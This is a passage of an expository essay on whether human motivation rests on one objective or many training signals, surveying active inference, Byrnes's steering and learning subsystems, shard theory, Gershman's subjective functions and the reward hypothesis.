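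The discussion under Worley's proposal centred on the same point. One commenter argued that a model of the future is a prediction if its owner adjusts it to fit the world, and an intention if she adjusts the world to fit it. On this view, a "prediction" that can't change is a target. Worley accepted "set point", the engineering term for a control system's target, as a clearer term for such cases. He later acknowledged that he was increasingly thinking of control systems in general, and that he spoke of prediction error partly because it made other theories easier to connect.

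His main critic pointed out that predicting something and wanting it lead to different behaviour. A camper who predicts that her friend will bring the tent leaves her own at home, while one who only wants him to bring it calls to remind him. The critic also doubted that holding a prediction fixed would make a system strive for anything. A system that learns by correcting its predictions would be stuck with a false belief. To make the belief come true, some other part of the system would have to plan ahead and treat the error as a punishment, as a reinforcement learner does. Another participant thought this went too far, because a single prediction can cover a long sequence, as when someone hears the start of "Happy Birthday" and predicts the next half minute.

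Active inference does include planning, but the preferences it uses are easy to translate into rewards. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* notes that one can read them as exponentiated rewards:

p ∝ exp(R)

If a normal temperature has a reward R of 0 and an abnormal one has −2.20, their exponentials are 1 and about 0.11. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same expectations as before.

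*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that using a single objective for perception, control and learning removes the need to design a separate reward. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes active inference as working without explicit rewards, and cites a growing number of experiments in which it often did about as well as standard reinforcement learning.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, are less convinced that active inference eliminates reward. They note that large applications commonly give the agent the reward as something it expects to observe. In their view, choosing an agent's preferences "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function.

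They also trained simulated agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. All the agents used the same free energy formulas but had different preferences, so the differences in their results came from the preferences. Agents with a target square for every step all succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Agents with only a final destination learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but found all six of the shortest routes.

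The objective was also less unified than the theory suggests. The agents chose between routes by adding each route's free energy, which reflects how well the route fits what they have observed, to its expected free energy. In agents with looser targets for each step, free energy favoured one of the successful routes while expected free energy counted against it.

Friston accepts part of the criticism. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), he, Da Costa and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. They say it becomes a falsifiable theory once someone commits to a specific model of a particular creature. Steven Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, likewise distinguishes the principle, which he considers unfalsifiable, from a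 narrower hypothesis about the cortex and thalamus that could be false. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* finds none of his objections both valid and strong, but raises a different doubt about active inference as a general theory of agency, and compares the theory to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful despite its limits.

The theory measures the value of information and the value of reaching a goal in the same units, so it does more than rename goals. But it doesn't explain why a person wants warmth, food or her children's safety until someone specifies which expectations her brain holds fixed and how strongly. Those details would be much the same as a list of her drives and their weights. Researchers would have to discover them by studying people, because the formula allows almost any list.

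## The view that the brain is trained by many signals

If researchers have to identify a brain's drives anyway, they can treat them as separate training signals from the start. Engineers already train different parts of one network on different losses, and change those losses during training. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggest in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that the brain does the same. In their hypothesis, brain areas learn particular jobs by reducing loss functions, which they call cost functions. These functions differ between areas and change as a child develops, and the learning takes place within structures that evolution has already specialised. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces errors in predicting what the eyes see. An area could compute its own loss or receive it from another area.

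Their argument starts from the fact that hardly anyone tells a baby the correct answer to anything. A baby sees an enormous number of unlabelled scenes, but an algorithm that only looks for patterns in them might not learn what a human needs to know, or might learn it in the wrong order. For example, the direction of someone's gaze is a tiny detail of a scene, but a child can learn a lot from it about what that person is thinking. Evolution could solve this by building in a series of losses that direct each stage of learning. Encoding a loss that leads a brain to the solution may also take up much less of the genome than encoding the solution itself.

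### A curriculum for faces and hands

The main example is face recognition. Genes could build a crude detector that responds to two dots above a line, and babies are drawn to such patterns from birth. The detector would pick out likely faces, which would train a second network to recognise faces properly. Later, error signals from areas that process social reward would train the second network to distinguish important expressions, such as smiles and frowns. That network would therefore have one loss early in life and a different one later.

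A network trained by such crude rules can become more accurate than the rules themselves. Marblestone and his co-authors give the example of a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. Its only built-in knowledge of hands was a detector for events in which one thing sets another moving. Hands often do this, so the model labelled the likely movers as hands. From these examples it learned what hands look like and where they are on the body, which allowed it to recognise hands without relying on their motion. Each cue helped to correct the others, and the model became more accurate than any of the rules it started with. It then learned to tell where people were looking, by assuming that faces tend to point towards hands. The model shows that such a curriculum can work, but psychologists were still investigating in 2016 whether infants use this one.

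Marblestone returned to the idea in his 2025 Asterisk essay, arguing that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but neglected training signals. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he compares the brain's losses to a large body of code that generates a curriculum. Patel points out that this could explain how a small genome produces such a capable brain, since a program can define a reward in one line.

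### Byrnes's two subsystems

The newer version of Marblestone's view relies on the work of Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series he last revised in 2026, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region has to learn before it is useful. The regions that do, which he calls the learning subsystem, make up more than 90% of the brain's volume and include the cortex (the folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. The rest, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep in the brain. Genes largely fix what these regions do.

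Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that contains its specific rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return from Texas. When the body is short of food, one rule in the brain might produce hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain. Other rules trigger actions directly, which is useful when a single mistake could be fatal. For example, a mouse runs away when a dark blob expands above it, because the blob is often a bird.

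The mouse's visual cortex might also learn to detect such blobs, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, so they can't wire those neurons to the escape circuit. Byrnes therefore thinks the steering subsystem needs its own senses. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure with built-in detectors for things like motion and threats.

Social feelings raise the same problem in a harder form. Marblestone gives the example of the shame he would feel if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist, so something has to connect that concept to the shame.

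Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls "Thought Assessors", make the connection. Each predictor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one for flinching or crying. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence. Suppose a small dark thing runs towards a man and he flinches. If the neurons that represent "spider" were active just beforehand, the flinch predictor will come to rely on them. When someone later tells him there is a spider on his back, the predictor responds even though he hasn't seen it.

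Laughter shows how innate rules and learned concepts could influence each other over many years. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, and play lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing without getting hurt. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are signs of mild danger and stronger signs of safety. Being tickled by her father meets both conditions, so a baby laughs without having learned anything about humour. A predictor then learns what tends to precede her laughter, perhaps her father's grin and raised hands, and soon she laughs before he touches her. As she grows up, she learns about subtler dangers, such as embarrassment, and other predictors connect these to the innate signals for danger and safety. A joke that briefly seems threatening and then turns out to be harmless can now trigger the same circuit that tickling did. The laughter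 also trains the learning subsystem to class the situation as playful or friendly.

Marblestone reports that researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats. But Byrnes admits in *A Theory of Laughter* that he can't say exactly which group of neurons carries out his rule.

### Which signal trains which part

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes assigns different losses to different parts of the learning subsystem. Sensory prediction error trains the world model, which a person uses to predict events. Reward prediction error trains an evaluator, or "critic", which estimates whether something is a good idea. Innate drives supply the reward.

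Suppose a girl drops a ball on purpose, expecting it to bounce, but it lands on her foot with a thud and hurts. Because the ball didn't bounce, her world model changes what it predicts about that ball. Because the pain is worse than she expected, her evaluator lowers the value it estimates for dropping balls. If the ball had landed next to her foot, only the first of these corrections would have happened. The other predictors have their own errors, such as the difference between a predicted flinch and an actual one, so on this account a person has many losses in the engineer's sense.

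Byrnes agrees with Friston's followers that the brain learns by reducing sensory prediction error, but he doesn't think this is enough to train good decisions. He compares the brain to AlphaZero, which could learn to win at chess or to lose on purpose, depending on which result was rewarded. Similarly, he thinks human and squirrel brains use roughly similar learning algorithms, but that the human brainstem rewards social status while the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

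Byrnes also distinguishes loss functions from goals. He says people "definitely have loss functions" in their brains, but he isn't sure it makes sense to say they have a utility function. If they do, it must be full of learned concepts, such as their children leading fulfilling lives, which innate circuits can't refer to directly. A wish to get out of debt, for example, comes from innate drives and what a person has learned about money.

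*Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning when cortical memory is limited* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for different brain regions to learn different things. Farrell and Toyoizumi compared ways of using a limited memory and found that, when the rewarded states change often, it can be better to store the general structure of the environment than the location of the current reward. For example, someone who knows a town's streets can still find bread after the usual bakery closes. In their model, the cortex learns this structure while regions below it learn from reward. The result explains why separate objectives could be useful, but it doesn't show that the brain has them.

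### One signal that keeps or discards a thought

In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes also argues that one signal determines what a person does next, which makes his account a less clear case for many signals. He calls this signal valence, meaning how motivating a thought is, and considers felt pleasantness a different signal.

When a woman thinks of opening a window, the thought has positive or negative valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and she may get up and open the window. If it is negative, her brain drops the thought and produces another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while conditions are good and otherwise turns in a random direction. He suspects human valence descends from a similar control signal in worm-like animals that lived 600 million years ago.

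Valence has features of both reward and value. It responds directly to events, as a reward does, because innate circuits make it negative when something hurts and positive when a hungry person eats. It can also anticipate events, as a value does, so the thought of walking to a shop for sweets can be motivating even though the walk is dull.

Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem tracks hundreds of innate variables, including blood pressure, salt level, loneliness and the urge to laugh. Valence is one of them, but it alone determines whether the current thought stays. Byrnes calls valence a "final common pathway", a term neuroscientists use for the neurons that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Many brain systems influence those neurons, but muscles respond only to signals from the neurons themselves.

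This makes his position a mixture of the first view and the third. Valence is a single number, but it isn't an objective function in the usual sense, because it applies to thoughts, and a person can think about one outcome in many ways. Going to the gym may be appealing when a man thinks of it as keeping his New Year's resolution and unappealing when he thinks of the noise and the smell. Byrnes says that the visit itself has no definite valence. To calculate the man's total from a list of outcomes, someone would also need to know how he would think about each one.

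Byrnes also believes the brain has several reinforcement learning systems. The main one evaluates whether something is good for the person overall, and narrower ones have their own rewards. In movement, for example, the main system would choose what to reach for, and a narrow system would learn how to control the muscles, with a reward for reaching the target smoothly and with little effort. A narrow system could improve by its own measure while the person did worse overall, much as an automatic correction pulled Taylor and Ivry's volunteers off target.

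The claim about valence is hard to test by watching what people do. Byrnes says that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should sound almost tautological. If someone does something she dreads, he infers that some aspect of it motivated her, perhaps the idea of getting it over with. He accepts that a critic could deny that the signal exists. To settle that, researchers would have to find neurons whose activity keeps or removes thoughts in the way he describes.

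### Evidence from mice, flies and songbirds

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons into types by which genes are active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions. Many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, where one estimated there might be 1,000 types. The learning regions (the cortex, striatum and cerebellum) contain far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types. The number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons across the deep regions, but only slowly across the learning regions.

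Marblestone explains to Patel why innate circuits would need so many cell types. A learning network can start with a repetitive structure and let experience adjust the connections. Two neurons that have to connect without learning need particular proteins that make them link up when they meet, and those proteins make them distinct types.

The atlases fit Byrnes's division well, but they are weaker evidence that the brain has many training signals. Chen and Macosko give the swallowing circuit as an example of a steering circuit. It activates dozens of muscles in order and coordinates them with breathing, and it could do so without training any other part of the brain. A region can therefore contain many cell types and still send out few training signals. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their division, so their interpretation doesn't independently confirm his, though the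 cell counts don't depend on that interpretation.

Experiments that stimulate these regions are more informative. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Case studies describe people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. The results suggest that different circuits produce different motives. They don't show how each motive affects learning, or whether all of them do so through a single reward signal.

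In fruit flies, the training signals are separate. A fly has about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Each kind sends its signal to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, where it trains the response to smells. One compartment can learn that a smell predicts food while another learns that a smell predicts harm. This resembles what Byrnes proposes for his predictors, but the last common ancestor of flies and humans lived about 700 million years ago. Recordings of dopamine in mammals, which a later section covers, test the idea more directly.

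Songbirds show that a brain can produce a training signal from something it has learned. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times without anyone rewarding him. His dopamine neurons respond when a note is closer to or further from the memorised song. According to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress these error signals when he sings to a mate, so he performs the song without changing it.

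*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the circuit that memorises the song also computes the error in the bird's attempts. While the young bird listens to his tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the activity that the song produces. It times the cancellation using signals from an area that controls singing. Suppose one of the tutor's notes normally produces an activity of 5, and the circuit learns to subtract 5 at that moment. When the bird later sings the note correctly, no activity remains. If his note produces 7, the remaining 2 signals an error.

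The researchers simulated four versions of the circuit and compared them with recordings from adult finches. During the recordings, a computer played bursts of noise over half of the targeted syllables. The researchers also recorded the birds after deafening them. The version that learned through inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, matched the recordings best. Its error signal was good enough to train a simple reinforcement learning program to copy real songs. Because the recordings came from adults, they test only indirectly how young birds acquire the signal.

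The finch is the clearest example here of a specialised objective, because the error depends on how well he sings, not on food or safety. The finch also shows that sensory and reward errors can be stages of one process, since the mismatch between two sounds is a sensory error that the dopamine neurons turn into a reward signal for practising.

### Disagreements about the cortex and the arbiter

Many neuroscientists think the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. If every area also learns by predicting its inputs, the whole cortex might share one loss, and areas would differ only because they receive different data. An area that responds to written words supports this possibility. It appears in roughly the same place in different people, but reading depends on culture, so genes alone can't explain it.

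*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* acknowledges this example, but says that differences in local losses might still contribute to such areas. It suggests that the cortex could use one learning algorithm everywhere while other circuits supply each area with a different loss. However, the cortex contains more than forty types of cell, and some researchers think its areas are more specialised than they look. Chen and Macosko interpret the modest variation between areas as adjustments to shared algorithms. Marblestone himself now considers it possible that every area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. If so, the 2016 claim that losses differ between areas would be wrong about much of the cortex, but Byrnes's version could still be right, because it places most of the variety in the steering subsystem and the predictors.

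Researchers could test for separate losses by training artificial networks on different candidate losses and checking which network responds most like the neurons in a given area. They could also disturb a circuit and see whether it returns to a state where the proposed loss is low. But *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that no existing technology can follow large numbers of connections closely while an animal learns, and that connections also change for reasons unrelated to learning. Its panelists disagreed about whether experiments could even show if the brain's objectives compete or cooperate.

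The specific circuits Byrnes proposes are even more speculative. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and tells Patel that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. He thinks researchers will need much better maps of the brain. The theory does make some testable predictions, for example that most of the learned predictors are in the striatum and nearby regions.

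Critics also complain that the two subsystems resemble the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a rational cortex on top of an older, reptilian brain. Byrnes rejects that history. He points out that the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems, and he assigns the drives for love and fairness, as well as hunger, to the steering subsystem.

The idea of many signals also leaves open what decides between them when they conflict. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as an arbiter that turns different needs into pleasure, pain and drive, but they don't explain how it weighs one need against another. Byrnes thinks valence decides. He says he has heard no other solution that makes sense to him, which resembles the "How else?" argument for a common currency.

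A single signal need not always favour one drive, because the reward from satisfying each drive can level off, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Suppose the total reward is log(food) + log(status), and each hour of effort brings one unit of either. Someone with ten hours gets about 3.2 by dividing them equally, but only about 2.2 by spending nine on food and one on status.

Like the common currency, the need to choose between actions doesn't show that learning uses one signal. The brain of the girl with the ball could learn from both errors without adding them together. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording also allow for a compromise in which the whole brain slowly improves by one measure while individual areas learn faster by their own. They suggest disturbing a small area and measuring how far the resulting learning spreads, which would show how much of the brain shares a loss.

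## The view that people make their own objectives

Even a complete list of the signals that train a person's brain might not reveal what the person wants. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws, but rewarding them brings the dog closer to standing. Alex Turner uses this example to argue that reward is a tool for changing how a learner thinks and acts, and that it need not describe what the learner ends up pursuing.

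### How reward can shape a person without becoming the goal

Turner imagines someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". Researchers call this credit assignment. None of these thoughts was about reward, so she becomes more likely to see her friends and eat pizza, not to seek reward itself. If she had been thinking about how the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, her brain would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepts that some people come to care about reward for its own sake, but he expects this to be a weaker motive in most people, who grow attached to friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

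Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers. Training favours whatever gets the most reward, but it equally favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If a learner gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and the only red object is there, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

Some proofs that reinforcement learning finds the most rewarding behaviour assume that the learner evaluates every possible state. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 100 and is five steps away. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, such a learner would value setting out for the drug at 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59. If its other options were worth at most 20, it would set out, even if the drug was on the other side of the world.

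A woman who has never taken the drug has never received the reward of 100. She estimates the drug's value from what she has heard and from the other things she cares about, and her estimate might be −5. The prediction error that would correct this estimate, 100 − (−5) = 105, occurs only if she takes the drug. She foresees that the drug would change what she wants and make her neglect her friends, so she refuses it.

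In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes such a refusal as a learned value function overriding an innate reward function. Some people also change the reward to match their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

But Byrnes also thinks that reward keeps reshaping people's desires to match what they find rewarding. The woman's refusal is stable partly because she never tries the drug. Reward can more easily change values that people act on every day. If a man values his morning run but it always feels worse than he expected, each run should make the next one less appealing.

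Turner suggested in his 2022 essay that its main lessons hold for reinforcement learning in general. In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses algorithms that adjust a learner's tendencies to act without building a model of the world. Critics object that people do plan with such a model, and that a planner that compares options by their predicted reward is seeking reward. Turner himself suspects that most people, unless they needed the food, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. So reward can become part of what a person wants, but his argument gives good reason to doubt that it must.

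### Values that depend on the situation

Turner developed these ideas into shard theory with Quintin Pope. According to CHAI's summary, the theory treats values as influences on decisions, or "shards", which form through past rewards and become active in particular situations. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this produces a friendship shard.

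*shard theory is it true for humans* describes another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to keep track of where it might be. In the theory, the juice shard then "bids" for plans that the baby expects to lead to juice, and other shards bid for or against those plans.

The woman who refuses the drug may therefore not have one settled value for it, since different shards can be active when she considers much the same outcome. Suppose that at home her concern for her health counts 3 against taking it and nothing counts in favour. At a party, a wish to fit in might count 4 in favour, so she wavers or gives in.

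Shard theory doesn't specify how many shards a person has, which neurons form them or how their bids combine. It also predicts that people with different histories of reward will have different values, so it is compatible with almost any values a person has. Supporters say it is easier to test by checking its assumptions. It would be wrong if the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built in most values as separate modules.

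Even if shard theory is right, one reward may have trained all of a person's shards. Pope and Turner deny that this reward describes what the person pursues.

### Gershman's subjective functions

People also take up goals that nobody has ever rewarded them for achieving. In 2009, Terry Burrows set a world record by cleaning three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds. By 2014, Bruce Masters had visited 46,495 pubs. Gershman, who gives these examples, proposes that people choose their goals with a "subjective function", a higher-level function that scores possible goals.

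At the lower level of his model, a person has a goal and learns how to reach it. In the simplest version, her reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 in every other state, so a new goal gives her a new reward function. At the upper level, the subjective function scores goals. The scores depend on her own state, including what she currently expects, so two people with the same abilities and opportunities can score the same goal differently.

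She could score goals by their value, but then she would keep choosing whatever was easiest to reach. Having found her way to the end of a maze, she would stay there or walk the same route again and again. Gershman wants a score that attracts people to a goal they can achieve and then releases them. He proposes the expected prediction error, which is the discounted total of the reward prediction errors that a person would meet on the way:

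U = average of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Let V̂ be her estimate of a state's value and V its true value, given how she acts. The first two terms are

δ₀ = r₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

The estimate γV̂(s₁) is added in the first line and subtracted in the second, so it cancels. Each later estimate cancels in the same way, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the rewards and her starting estimate remain. The rewards, with their discounts, average out to V, so

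U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

This result assumes that she doesn't revise her estimates while the errors are being added up, and that the estimates don't grow without limit.

Suppose a pianist is thinking of learning a new piece. Its true value to her is 10, but she estimates it at 6. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and all the reward comes at the end. If her estimate is 8 halfway through, the first prediction error is 8 − 6 = 2 and the second is 10 − 8 = 2, for a total of 4. If practice goes badly and her halfway estimate is 3, the errors are −3 and 7, which also add up to 4.

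Once she knows that the piece is worth 10, U is 10 − 10 = 0, so the piece no longer attracts her, though it is worth as much as before. A piece worth 10 that she estimates at 12 scores −2. A piece that she knows is far too hard for her has a true value and an estimate of about 0, so it also scores about 0. The formula therefore favours goals that are neither too easy nor too hard.

Gershman's theory and Friston's both rely on prediction errors, but Friston's learner reduces surprise, while Gershman's looks for pleasant surprises. The sign of the error matters because a person who sought surprises of every kind might often end up in unpleasant situations.

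People do still play pieces they have mastered. Gershman allows for this by mixing the two scores, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With α at 0.2, the new piece scores 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2. After she has mastered it, it scores 2, and a mastered piece worth 5 scores 1. So she prefers to learn something new, but if there is nothing new to learn, she plays the better of the old pieces.

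If people can choose their own reward functions, we might expect them to choose one that makes everything wonderful. Under U this wouldn't work for long, because bliss that a person fully expects produces no error. Under the mixed score it would still partly work, because expected bliss still has value. Gershman suggests that differences in α could make some people more prone to self-deception than others.

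It is less clear how the pianist could calculate the error of 4. She would need to know the true value, but if she did, her estimate would already be 10. She must predict the error in some other way, perhaps from her experience that new pieces usually turn out better than she expects. Gershman describes a program called Positive Error Bias that learns to estimate the error each action will bring, but he says his own framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

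### Evidence from adaptation, payments and play

Much of Gershman's evidence comes from experiments done decades before his theory, so it shows that he can explain known results, not that he predicted them. One study found that lottery winners were generally no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. This fits the idea that a goal motivates people less once they have reached it. It could also mean only that pleasure fades as people's expectations rise, whatever makes them choose their next goal. He also cites an experiment, covered in a later section, in which recent prediction errors predicted people's reported well-being.

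People often prefer payments that rise over time to payments that fall, even when the rising series pays less in total. They also prefer discomfort that decreases. Standard economic theory has trouble explaining this, because people who discount the future should want the larger payments first. Gershman argues that before a person reaches a goal, her prediction errors roughly track how fast the goal's estimated value is rising, so a rising series feels like progress.

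His formula doesn't obviously give the same answer. If a worker knows the whole schedule of payments and estimates its value correctly, U is 0 whether the payments rise or fall. The explanation works only if her estimates lag behind what she knows.

The theory makes more distinctive predictions about information. People who overestimate their prospects will avoid news that would lower their estimate, and people who underestimate them will seek news. Gershman notes that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid the genetic test. Pigeons, by contrast, sought information. They chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always gave food, as long as coloured lights signalled early whether food was coming. When the lights carried no information, the pigeons strongly preferred the certain food.

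Gershman supposes that the pigeons underestimated the reward because of the delay between the light and the food. Pigeons make this choice mainly when the delay is long, which supports this explanation. But the theory can explain either seeking or avoiding information, depending on whether their estimate of the reward is too low or too high. A strong test would measure the estimate before observing the choice.

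Children's play shows more directly that people can change their goals and then pursue the new ones efficiently. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, 4- and 5-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. When the experimenters asked for a pencil, most children took an easy one, but when the experimenters suggested playing a game to get a pencil, children tended to jump for the high ones. In another version, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to get the stickers all walked straight to the box, while most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

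Gershman suggests that the children chose goals with less predictable results, which would teach them about their own abilities. But they might have jumped because jumping is fun, or because they had learned that games have obstacles. The experiments show that the children changed their goals, but not that expected prediction error caused the change.

Newer studies examine how people choose their goals. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), 175 people played an alchemy game. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. They received no payment or other outside reward for success and saw only whether the flask filled up.

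A player could make progress by ruling out recipes, even if every attempt failed. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes, so a player who had ruled out 9 had only a quarter of the search left. Molinaro and colleagues found that this hidden progress explained people's choices of potion better than visible improvement did, although players differed in how they chose. The result supports the general idea that people choose goals partly by the progress they expect. It doesn't test Gershman's formula, because the researchers measured how much of the search remained, not the gap between V and V̂.

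In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), which also used a potion game, people chose the same potion as on the previous turn about 54% of the time. They may have been staying with a goal until they mastered it, as Gershman would expect, or just being persistent. Gershman cites other studies in which people stuck with goals that were no longer promising.

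### Whether this is one objective after all

U looks like a single objective for choosing goals, even though Gershman suggests that the search for a single objective may be misguided. He grants that anyone can rewrite his two-level model as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one fixed reward function by treating the person's goals and expectations as part of her state, much as Keramati and Gutkin's model treats hunger.

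An exact rewriting would predict the same choices, but those choices could be harder to compute. Suppose a town has 100 locations and a woman has 20 possible errands. The rewritten problem has at least 2,000 combinations of location and errand. If she first settles on an errand, she has to plan over only 100 locations. This shortcut can also leave her pursuing a bad goal for too long, so a psychologist who wants to understand her mistakes has reason to model her choice of errand separately from her planning.

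The rewriting also hides how much a researcher would have to discover before writing the function down. Gershman gives the example of having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. In the rewritten model, parenthood is part of the state and the reward function never changes, but only because it already includes every way in which experience could change the person.

Even U doesn't determine what a person wants. The rule "Choose goals that will turn out better than you expect" could lead one person to the piano and another to chess. If Gershman is right, people may share a fixed rule for choosing goals while having no fixed ranking of outcomes. Whether this counts as one objective depends on whether "objective" means the rule or the goals it selects.

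The rule does answer an objection that de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, raises against the idea that reward consists in achieving one's goals. Acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs an aim. If only goals can provide that aim, it is hard to see how a person acquires her first goal. A built-in subjective function would give her a starting point, but it would be one objective she hadn't made herself.

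His own proposal is that a person has a fixed target, a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about this target rather than the target itself, much as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away an object is. Her estimates of basic value change as evidence comes in. She can also revise them by reasoning, for example by wanting a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. A drug produces misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and she can disregard that evidence once she knows it is misleading.

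So a person who refuses the drug may still have a single objective, though her refusal is evidence against the simpler theory that she is trying to maximise the signal itself. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, so it is hard to identify apart from what people are motivated to do. He also accepts that a learner can fail to find the target if its signals are systematically misleading, as when it treats sweetness as a sign that food is healthy.

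### How innate signals limit what people can value

The brain's reward system and the need to survive limit the goals people can make for themselves. Under shard theory, values form around whatever triggers reward, so a child whose brain gave no reward for company would have trouble learning to value friendship. Gershman points out that anyone who enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't survive long.

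Genes may act indirectly. One reader who found shard theory broadly convincing asked how it fits with evidence that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome probably contains no mathematics. Genes could affect how a brain region learns without specifying what it learns.

Other people also help determine what becomes rewarding. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) examines social learning and conditioned reinforcement as two ways people could acquire their reward functions. In conditioned reinforcement, something becomes rewarding through its association with an existing reward.

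Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* how an innate signal could support a value that no gene specifies. If a teenager's friends admire baggy jeans, he feels some pride when he wears a pair, because he imagines their approval and an innate drive for approval makes that thought rewarding. The clothes he values therefore depend on his friends.

Compassion can extend even further from its origins. Byrnes thinks it begins with innate detectors for things like human faces and voices, which train a learned predictor. The predictor stops learning when nobody is present, but it keeps responding to thoughts about people. This would explain why most people don't learn to exploit friends who are out of sight. It could also explain why someone would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy, faceless aliens in exchange for a bubble tea, even if nobody would find out.

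The same drives make the evidence for freely chosen goals harder to interpret. Burrows may have wanted to clean windows faster because he expected to surprise himself, or because people admire record holders. Removing the audience wouldn't fully separate these explanations if Byrnes is right that people reward themselves with imagined approval thousands of times a day.

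## Whether several signals can be folded into one number

How many signals train a person would matter less if they could always be combined into one number without changing what the person does. Researchers call combining them scalarisation, and the simplest method is a weighted sum. For example, someone choosing a flat might add 2 points for each square metre, subtract 1 for each minute of commuting, and take the flat with the highest total.

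Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. This reward hypothesis implies that several signals can always be combined into one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton told them after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". We can prove mathematically which preferences a single reward can represent, but not whether the brain uses one.

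### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of what someone observes and does) and between gambles over those histories. It proves that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

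Completeness requires a person, given any two prospects, to prefer one or find them equally good. Someone who can do neither with justice and mercy violates it. Transitivity means that a man who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. Independence means that a girl who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if she likes apples best and chocolate least, there must be some gamble between an apple and chocolate that she finds exactly as good as getting a banana for sure.

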